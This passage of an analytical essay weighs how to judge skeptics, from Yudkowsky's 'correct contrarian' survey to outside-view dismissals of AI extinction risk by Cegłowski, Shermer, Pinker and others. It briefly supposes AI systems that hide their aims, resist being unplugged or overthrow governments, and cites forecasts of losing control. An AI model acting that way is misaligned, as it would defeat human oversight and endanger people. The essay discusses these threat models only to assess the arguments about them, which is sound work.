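The main criticism of the post is that its good skeptics are just the people who agree with Yudkowsky. His earlier post, *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), helps explain this suspicion. In it, he guesses that people who hold one unpopular opinion are more likely to hold others, and that a smaller group among them has unpopular opinions that tend to be correct. To find this group, he suggests surveying ten thousand educated people on a long list of disputed claims and looking for patterns in their answers.

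The survey needs some questions whose answers are already known. Yudkowsky proposes three "slam dunks": atheism is true, many-worlds is true, and philosophical zombies (imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness) are impossible. If people who gave all three answers were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he would look at cold fusion again. He also imagines asking a thousand economists about many-worlds and checking whether those who firmly accept it forecast the economy differently.

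The method works only if the known answers are correct. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and warns that adding less certain items, such as the worthlessness of ink blots, makes an error more likely. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, three answers have a 73% chance of all being right, but ten have only a 35% chance. Later research on the Rorschach test shows his worry was reasonable. Many-worlds, which he considered much safer, is still a minority view among physicists.

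One commenter asked how many-worlds could be a slam dunk for people who can't follow the mathematics, and said they should put more weight on polls of experts. The reply was that the answers only have to be true, and that respondents can reach them however they like, including by choosing the right physicists to trust. This is a fair account of how the survey would work, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust the person who determined which answers are correct. Expert polls can be wrong, but a reader can use them without first deciding which physicists are right.

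Another commenter predicted that "rationalist posers" would learn the approved answers and repeat them. Someone replied that you obviously wouldn't use those questions on readers of LessWrong. Once the answers are published, people can give them without doing the reasoning, which is the same problem that made the God test unreliable.

Yudkowsky did not intend the survey to replace argument. He says he mostly judges claims by "analyzing the actual arguments" and treats indirect signs as a supplement. In the 2010 post he also declines to propose a new litmus test. A reader can therefore discard all his examples and keep the inequality, as long as they test the skeptic on claims since settled by evidence that doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's judgment.

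### Hallquist's charge and Yudkowsky's record

The blogger Topher Hallquist made a harsher version of the criticism, accusing the LessWrong community of "crackpot tendencies". He objected to Yudkowsky's confidence about many-worlds, philosophy, cryonics and diet. Hallquist had signed up for cryonics himself, but he thought it highly unlikely that tiny machines would ever repair frozen brains. He defended Shermer for pointing out the lack of evidence. He was most troubled that Yudkowsky used such uncertain beliefs as reasons to distrust mainstream experts.

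In his reply, *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), Scott Alexander showed that Yudkowsky had told readers that many physicists disagreed with him about quantum mechanics, and had suggested they ask a physicist they trusted. Hallquist had also written that Yudkowsky was sure cryonics would work. Yudkowsky had given the core technology an 80–90% chance, but declined to estimate whether humanity would last long enough to use it. He called humanity's survival the weakest link. Alexander guessed that this came to about 7% overall. In a survey of LessWrong readers, those signed up for cryonics gave it an average 12% chance of working.

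The diet example holds up only in part. Yudkowsky relied on the journalist Gary Taubes to argue that nutrition scientists had ignored their own evidence and killed millions. Alexander judged about half of Taubes's claims wrong, a quarter right but already well known, and a quarter right and little known. He also thought Hallquist had misunderstood Taubes and attacked some of the correct claims.

Alexander corrects several unfair accusations, but he concedes that Yudkowsky is often "overconfident as heck", and he stays out of the dispute over quantum mechanics because he doesn't know the subject. So his reply doesn't justify grading skeptics on whether they accept many-worlds, which could be a mistake even if many-worlds is a reasonable minority view.

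The AI researcher Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. He reported that Drexler's rough estimate was 2013. In 2001, his institute guessed that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but said this was only a guess and depended on funding. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a small team making the decisive breakthrough in a basement with little computing power. Garfinkel argues that AI progress since then fits Hanson's side better, because it has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data.

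Garfinkel says that he picked these examples because they were bad, and that a full review would look better. A list of misses alone can't give an error rate, and Yudkowsky has disowned what he wrote before 2003. But the nanotechnology forecast matters for the Shermer case because its deadline fell in the same year that Yudkowsky criticized Shermer for mocking the technology. By then Yudkowsky was defending only the claim that nanotechnology was possible, which a missed date doesn't disprove. Still, all three forecasts expected too much too soon, and a grader with that tendency will be too hard on skeptics who say that a technology isn't coming soon.

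### How people misuse the test

Yudkowsky's readers proposed replacements for the God test almost immediately. One commenter on *Undiscriminating Skepticism* called global warming the perfect example, because many people on both sides hold their views for political reasons. Another gave "brownie points" to anyone who said that genes affect behavior, reasoning that most educated people believe only in upbringing and environment. A skeptic who passed that test would have failed with a third commenter, who defended a position close to the one it would penalize and pointed out that average IQ scores had risen far too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

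The graders were also guessing about what other people believed. Someone who suspected that educated people were badly informed about genetics looked for a poll on public attitudes to it. They found only an old one, and still held their suspicion even though its results suggested otherwise.

The example of race and IQ is more problematic. Commenters noted that people who hold taboo views on the subject may hide them, so a tester can't infer much from silence. Speaking up isn't clear evidence of independence either, because some circles reward taboo opinions, including belief in racial differences in ability. A tester who considers only what shocks the wider public can mistake conformity within those circles for independent thinking.

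The climate example shows a different weakness. Someone in a university department who denies human-caused warming is breaking with their circle, and may be able to name a professor of meteorology who agrees. This satisfies Yudkowsky's request to defend an unpopular belief, even though the belief is false.

Believers in pseudoscience can turn the complaint against their critics. In 1987 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi popularized the word "pseudoskeptic" for people who call themselves doubters but have already decided a claim is false. Supporters of psychic research and homeopathy now often use it against scientists who reject their claims. The accusation is sometimes accurate. After Mantell's death, a Pentagon officer insisted to reporters that the object was Venus but couldn't say who had checked. Many writers decided the Air Force was covering something up, and some took the apparent cover-up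 as support for flying saucers. The Venus explanation was bad and the military did have a secret, but it was almost certainly a balloon.

Exposing a bad skeptic can justify raising the probability of a claim, but only back to what it was before the skeptic's verdict lowered it. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 1% likely, then lowers the estimate to 0.2% because someone who seems as careful as Ben has rejected it. If the reader then learns that this person rejects everything, as Ann does, the estimate should return to 1%.

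## Judging outside-view dismissals of AI risk

In *Undiscriminating Skepticism*, Yudkowsky argues only that thinking machines are possible. He does not defend AI risk, the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and a skeptic could agree with him and still expect thinking machines to be harmless. His post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), from around the same time, is more relevant because in it he answers people who dismiss dramatic predictions about AI by pointing to failed prophecies.

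### From Christmas shopping to the end of the world

Taking the outside view means predicting how a case will turn out from the results of similar past cases, called its reference class. Taking the inside view means reasoning about the case's own details and causes.

The outside view's reputation comes from predictions about everyday tasks. Experimenters asked one group of people to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and on average this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a finishing date, expected on average to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In a similar study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it, which was also when they said they had finished such work in the past. Their past finishing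 times would have been a better guide than their plans.

A LessWrong user called taw applied this method to the Singularity, by which Yudkowsky usually means an explosion of intelligence as AI improves itself. In taw's view, belief in the Singularity belongs with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and since those beliefs have a 0% success rate, people should dismiss it out of hand. The same argument would apply to AI risk.

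Yudkowsky replied that predicting homework is like drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar draws. The student is the same, the task is nearly the same, and there are many past results. A prophecy in the Book of Daniel and a forecast about software have much less in common. His reply suggests four steps for judging this kind of dismissal.

1. List the past cases by name, because nobody can check "people have always predicted the end of the world".
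2. Ask whether the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other.
3. Try rival reference classes and compare their predictions.
4. Ask whether the skeptic would say the same thing if the danger were real. If so, the dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The third step causes the most trouble. Robin Hanson had compared AI to the rare moments in history when growth suddenly sped up, and Yudkowsky offered a third reference class to show how easily anyone can produce one.

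| Chosen by | Past cases | Prediction for AI |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | Nothing much happens |
| Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The economy starts doubling every week or two |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, the start of human design | A change so large that expecting continuity looks foolish |

Yudkowsky calls a dispute over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". Everyone can see which class fit once the outcome is known, but by then nobody needs the prediction. He preferred to reason about causes and accept vague conclusions, although when he had forecast specific dates, they had mostly been too early.

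The three classes provide little evidence about danger. Hanson's cases concern the speed of growth, and Yudkowsky's concern the size of the change. The arrival of humans was a disaster for many other large animals, but we can't estimate a rate of disaster from one case.

### What a record of zero is worth

Even an unbroken record of failure doesn't justify a probability of 0%. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will succeed as the number of past successes plus 1, divided by the number of past cases plus 2. It assumes that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before anyone counted the cases. With 0 successes in 100 cases, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1%, and with 0 in 1,000 it is about 0.1%.

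The rule works only if the cases are comparable. Someone who adds 900 more doomsday sects to a list of 100 lowers the estimate by a factor of ten without learning anything about computers.

The record is also misleading for predictions of human extinction. Nobody would be left to record a correct one, so any surviving record would show a 0% success rate however large the risk had been. Failed predictions of smaller disasters are better evidence, since people would have recorded the ones that came true. The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. The Industrial Revolution arguably did bring a new world, so counting a correct prediction of it would raise the rate above taw's 0%.

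### Hanson's reply

Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, so it was unfair to describe him as wanting to stop the debate. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't try to stop debate, but complained about one post in which Hanson had written that people cling to inside views partly to show off what they know. Another commenter pointed out that predicting a certain kind of evidence will be weak is different from refusing to hear it.

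Two years earlier, in *Parsing The Parable* (2008), Hanson had answered a story in which Yudkowsky's Plato argues that death resembles sleep and that souls therefore live on in Hades. Hanson said his growth comparison was neither the only outside view nor necessarily the best, and that inside and outside views are usually of roughly equal value. He also pointed out that when little is known, people disagree about which causes matter as well as which past cases to use. Showing that a reference class is poor therefore doesn't make the causal story any better. In the 2010 comments he asked Yudkowsky to examine how well others had done when they reasoned with ideas like "intelligence" and "self-improving".

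### Dropping the term

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people stop using the phrase. It originally meant predicting from the statistics of a reference class. He had since heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and distrusting anything weird, and he guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class at all. He complained that the other methods gain authority from the good results of reference classes. A person who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a dataset, or may be making a blanket dismissal because the idea sounds like science fiction.

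One reviewer thought permanently banning the term "outside view" went too far, since people misuse the word "truth" too, and suggested asking speakers what they mean instead. Kokotajlo called that sensible but stood by his proposal. For a reader judging a skeptic, asking what the skeptic means by the term is enough.

One of Kokotajlo's examples is a correction that people often make when judging AI risk. Those who think AI is a big deal are more likely to join the groups that discuss it, so a listener may discount what these groups believe. This worry is reasonable, because alarmed people spend years looking for arguments and pass on the best ones, while unimpressed people tend to leave and write nothing. A newcomer would therefore hear many good arguments for danger even if the danger were small.

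However, Kokotajlo notes that people choose the size of this discount by intuition and forget other biases, some of which may point the other way. For instance, many people are reluctant to believe anything that resembles a film plot. Selection also doesn't make any single argument invalid, so a reader can ignore how many arguments there are and check the strongest one.

### Cegłowski's cult

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski relied openly on the outside view in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), which Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) presented to new readers. He asks the audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour their case seems ironclad, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so he says the audience should conclude that they are a cult. Cegłowski similarly sees AI risk as a religion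 with a godlike machine, an urgent deadline and a need for money.

He names no past cases, and the cult is imaginary, so there is no success rate to examine. The argument is also weak on the fourth step, because people who had discovered a real danger would also sound urgent and ask for money. His best evidence of wishful thinking is that belief in superintelligence comes with four routes to immortality, which is a reason to distrust the promises about AI more than the warnings.

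Cegłowski also gives eleven arguments about the substance, so his dismissal is not a blanket one. He noticed in 2016 that AI was succeeding by training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, which was a good description of what followed. His suggestion that an AI would need decades of upbringing at human speed before it could threaten anyone has held up less well. Ten years later an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. He also argues that programmers can't even build a secure webcam, so they won't manage to give a self-improving machine reliable values, but that is a reason to worry if such a machine is possible.

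He opens the talk with an example of a much better way to dismiss a catastrophe. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They would have been equally right if they had dismissed the risk because no bomb had ever done so, but they would have said that about any bomb, whether or not it was safe.

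### Shermer's seven reasons

Michael Shermer, whose column on cryonics Yudkowsky had criticized, disputes Yudkowsky's warnings about AI in *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* (2024), an essay for Skeptic magazine that gives seven reasons to doubt that AI threatens human existence. Two of them depend heavily on history. He says that technology has never led to a utopia or a dystopia, and that it normally improves in small steps, as cars did when they gained seat belts, air bags and cruise control. He concludes that people would see trouble coming and have time to reprogram the machine.

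Mistakes in car design killed some people, but others survived to fix them. The two sides disagree about whether the same would be true of AI. Shermer's comparison would be a good guide if a system became dangerous over several years, but a poor one if it improved within months or hid its aims. He offers history as evidence that there will be time to fix mistakes, but whether there will be depends on how AI systems work.

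His other reasons are mostly about causes and deserve answers on their merits. One is that an AI without feelings can't want anything, and so can't act against human interests. Yet earlier in the essay he observes that IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without knowing it was playing, so a machine can evidently defeat people without wanting to.

Shermer also quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who says disaster requires a chain of five big ifs, from building a human-level AI to failing to pull the plug. Winfield calls the result improbable but gives no numbers. If each step had a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance, but at 90% each it would have about a 59% chance. Other chains could also end in disaster, so even accurate numbers for this one would not give the total risk.

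Shermer recommends a document that lists rogue AI among four risks worth discussing, and he calls for "measured caution". He argues before he mocks, which meets the standard of the 2010 post. His argument from history is the weakest part of his case.

### Ehrlich, Thunberg and Carter

A purer example is Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman*, which appeared in September 2026 after a former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The article compares his claim to three earlier warnings. Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve during the next decade. President Jimmy Carter said in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s. Greta Thunberg posted in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people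 stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The editors wrote that they would be concerned about AI if they hadn't heard countless such predictions before.

They at least name their cases, but the cases aren't much like AI risk. Ehrlich and Carter expected shortages, which people avoided by growing more food and finding more oil, whereas the warnings about AI aren't about a shortage. Thunberg's sentence sets a deadline for acting but no date for extinction, so it can't have failed yet, however doubtful it is. Even if all three count as failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 5 chance that the next warning is right. That figure is silly, but it shows how little three examples can prove. People could also make the same argument if AI were about to kill everyone.

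M. F. Robbins's *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (2026) opens with a sermon of 1014 in which the Archbishop of York told the English that the world was nearing its end. He was wrong about the apocalypse, but his listeners were in serious danger. Vikings had already driven the king abroad, and two years after the sermon a Danish prince took the throne.

### A skeptic with numbers

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is easier to learn from because he identifies the step he doubts. Many people who expect superintelligence soon think AI systems will make AI research so much more efficient that progress will be very fast even without more computing power or new data. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast recorded with Kokotajlo, Erdil says there is too little evidence for this and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years,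 while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

The odds at 50% are four times the odds at 20%. Patel had planned a debate but found that they agreed on more than he expected, including that society needs a plan in either case. A reader who heard only that Erdil was "skeptical" would miss this.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He also made predictions for 2027 that anyone can check in a year, including that AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Unlike someone who dismissed every claim about AI, Erdil had a forecast to revise, and he seems to have revised it, since Patel titled the first part of an earlier interview with him and a colleague "AGI will take another 3 decades".

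To get the chance of catastrophe from his 10–20%, he would have to multiply it by the chance that people lose control if the acceleration happens, then add the risk from slower routes. According to Hollis Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker called Scott Alexander's 25–30% estimate of extinction "moods with decimal points". Pinker has a point, because nobody can score a forecast of extinction. But people can check whether Erdil's laundry robots work, and a series of such results would show whose judgment of AI to trust.

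### Being wrong about speed

Pinker's own record shows the limits of that method. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that AI would get much better. In 2022, AI models failed at problems like adding one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail at them. GPT-4 did the sum easily. Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the examples, but three misses in the same direction are a good reason to discount Pinker's next forecast of what AI can't do.

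They are a much weaker reason to reject Pinker's views on AI's danger. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips, and he has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. That could be true even of a very capable machine. Suppose a skeptic once gave powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving soon and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. Raising the first number to 80% raises the combined risk from 0.1% to 0.8%, so the skeptic can have been badly wrong about when powerful AI would arrive and still think the risk is below 1%.

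The same applies to people who expect AI too early. The science writer Philip Ball dismisses AI insiders in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) partly because most of their predictions have been wrong. Those predictions are a better reference class than doomsday cults, since they at least come from the same people and concern the same subject. But if 2027 passes without the superintelligence Kokotajlo expects that year, his timing will look worse, and it will still be an open question whether people could control such a machine.

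### Who is going against their circle now?

In 2010, worrying about AI was an odd opinion almost everywhere outside forums like LessWrong. By 2026 it had become a tribal belief in parts of the AI industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He estimated a 1 in 3 chance that an AI would be able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down. The economics blogger Noah Smith reported in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that almost every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco was about AI rapidly improving itself.

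Alex Wennerberg thinks few people outside a small community take fears of extinction from AI very seriously. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), he recalls asking at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why opponents of data centers had so little to do with people who fear extinction, and the audience laughed at the question.

Someone at an AI company who voices this fear therefore shows about as little independence as an educated person who mocks astrology. The same is true of someone who mocks the fear at Marx's talk. Each would show more independence by voicing the other's opinion, but that wouldn't make either of them right.

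When people first voiced a view matters here, as it did for Dawes and psychotherapy. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander answers critics who think AI companies talk about extinction to promote their products or win favorable rules. He says the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. If so, they can't have been copying their present colleagues. But someone who has built a career on a belief may find that belief hard to give up.

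Alexander also cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company ties. More than half of those surveyed gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Experts can share a mistake, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make these researchers good at predicting its effects. But a skeptic who compares fear of AI to a UFO cult still has to explain why so many of the people who know the technology best share that fear.
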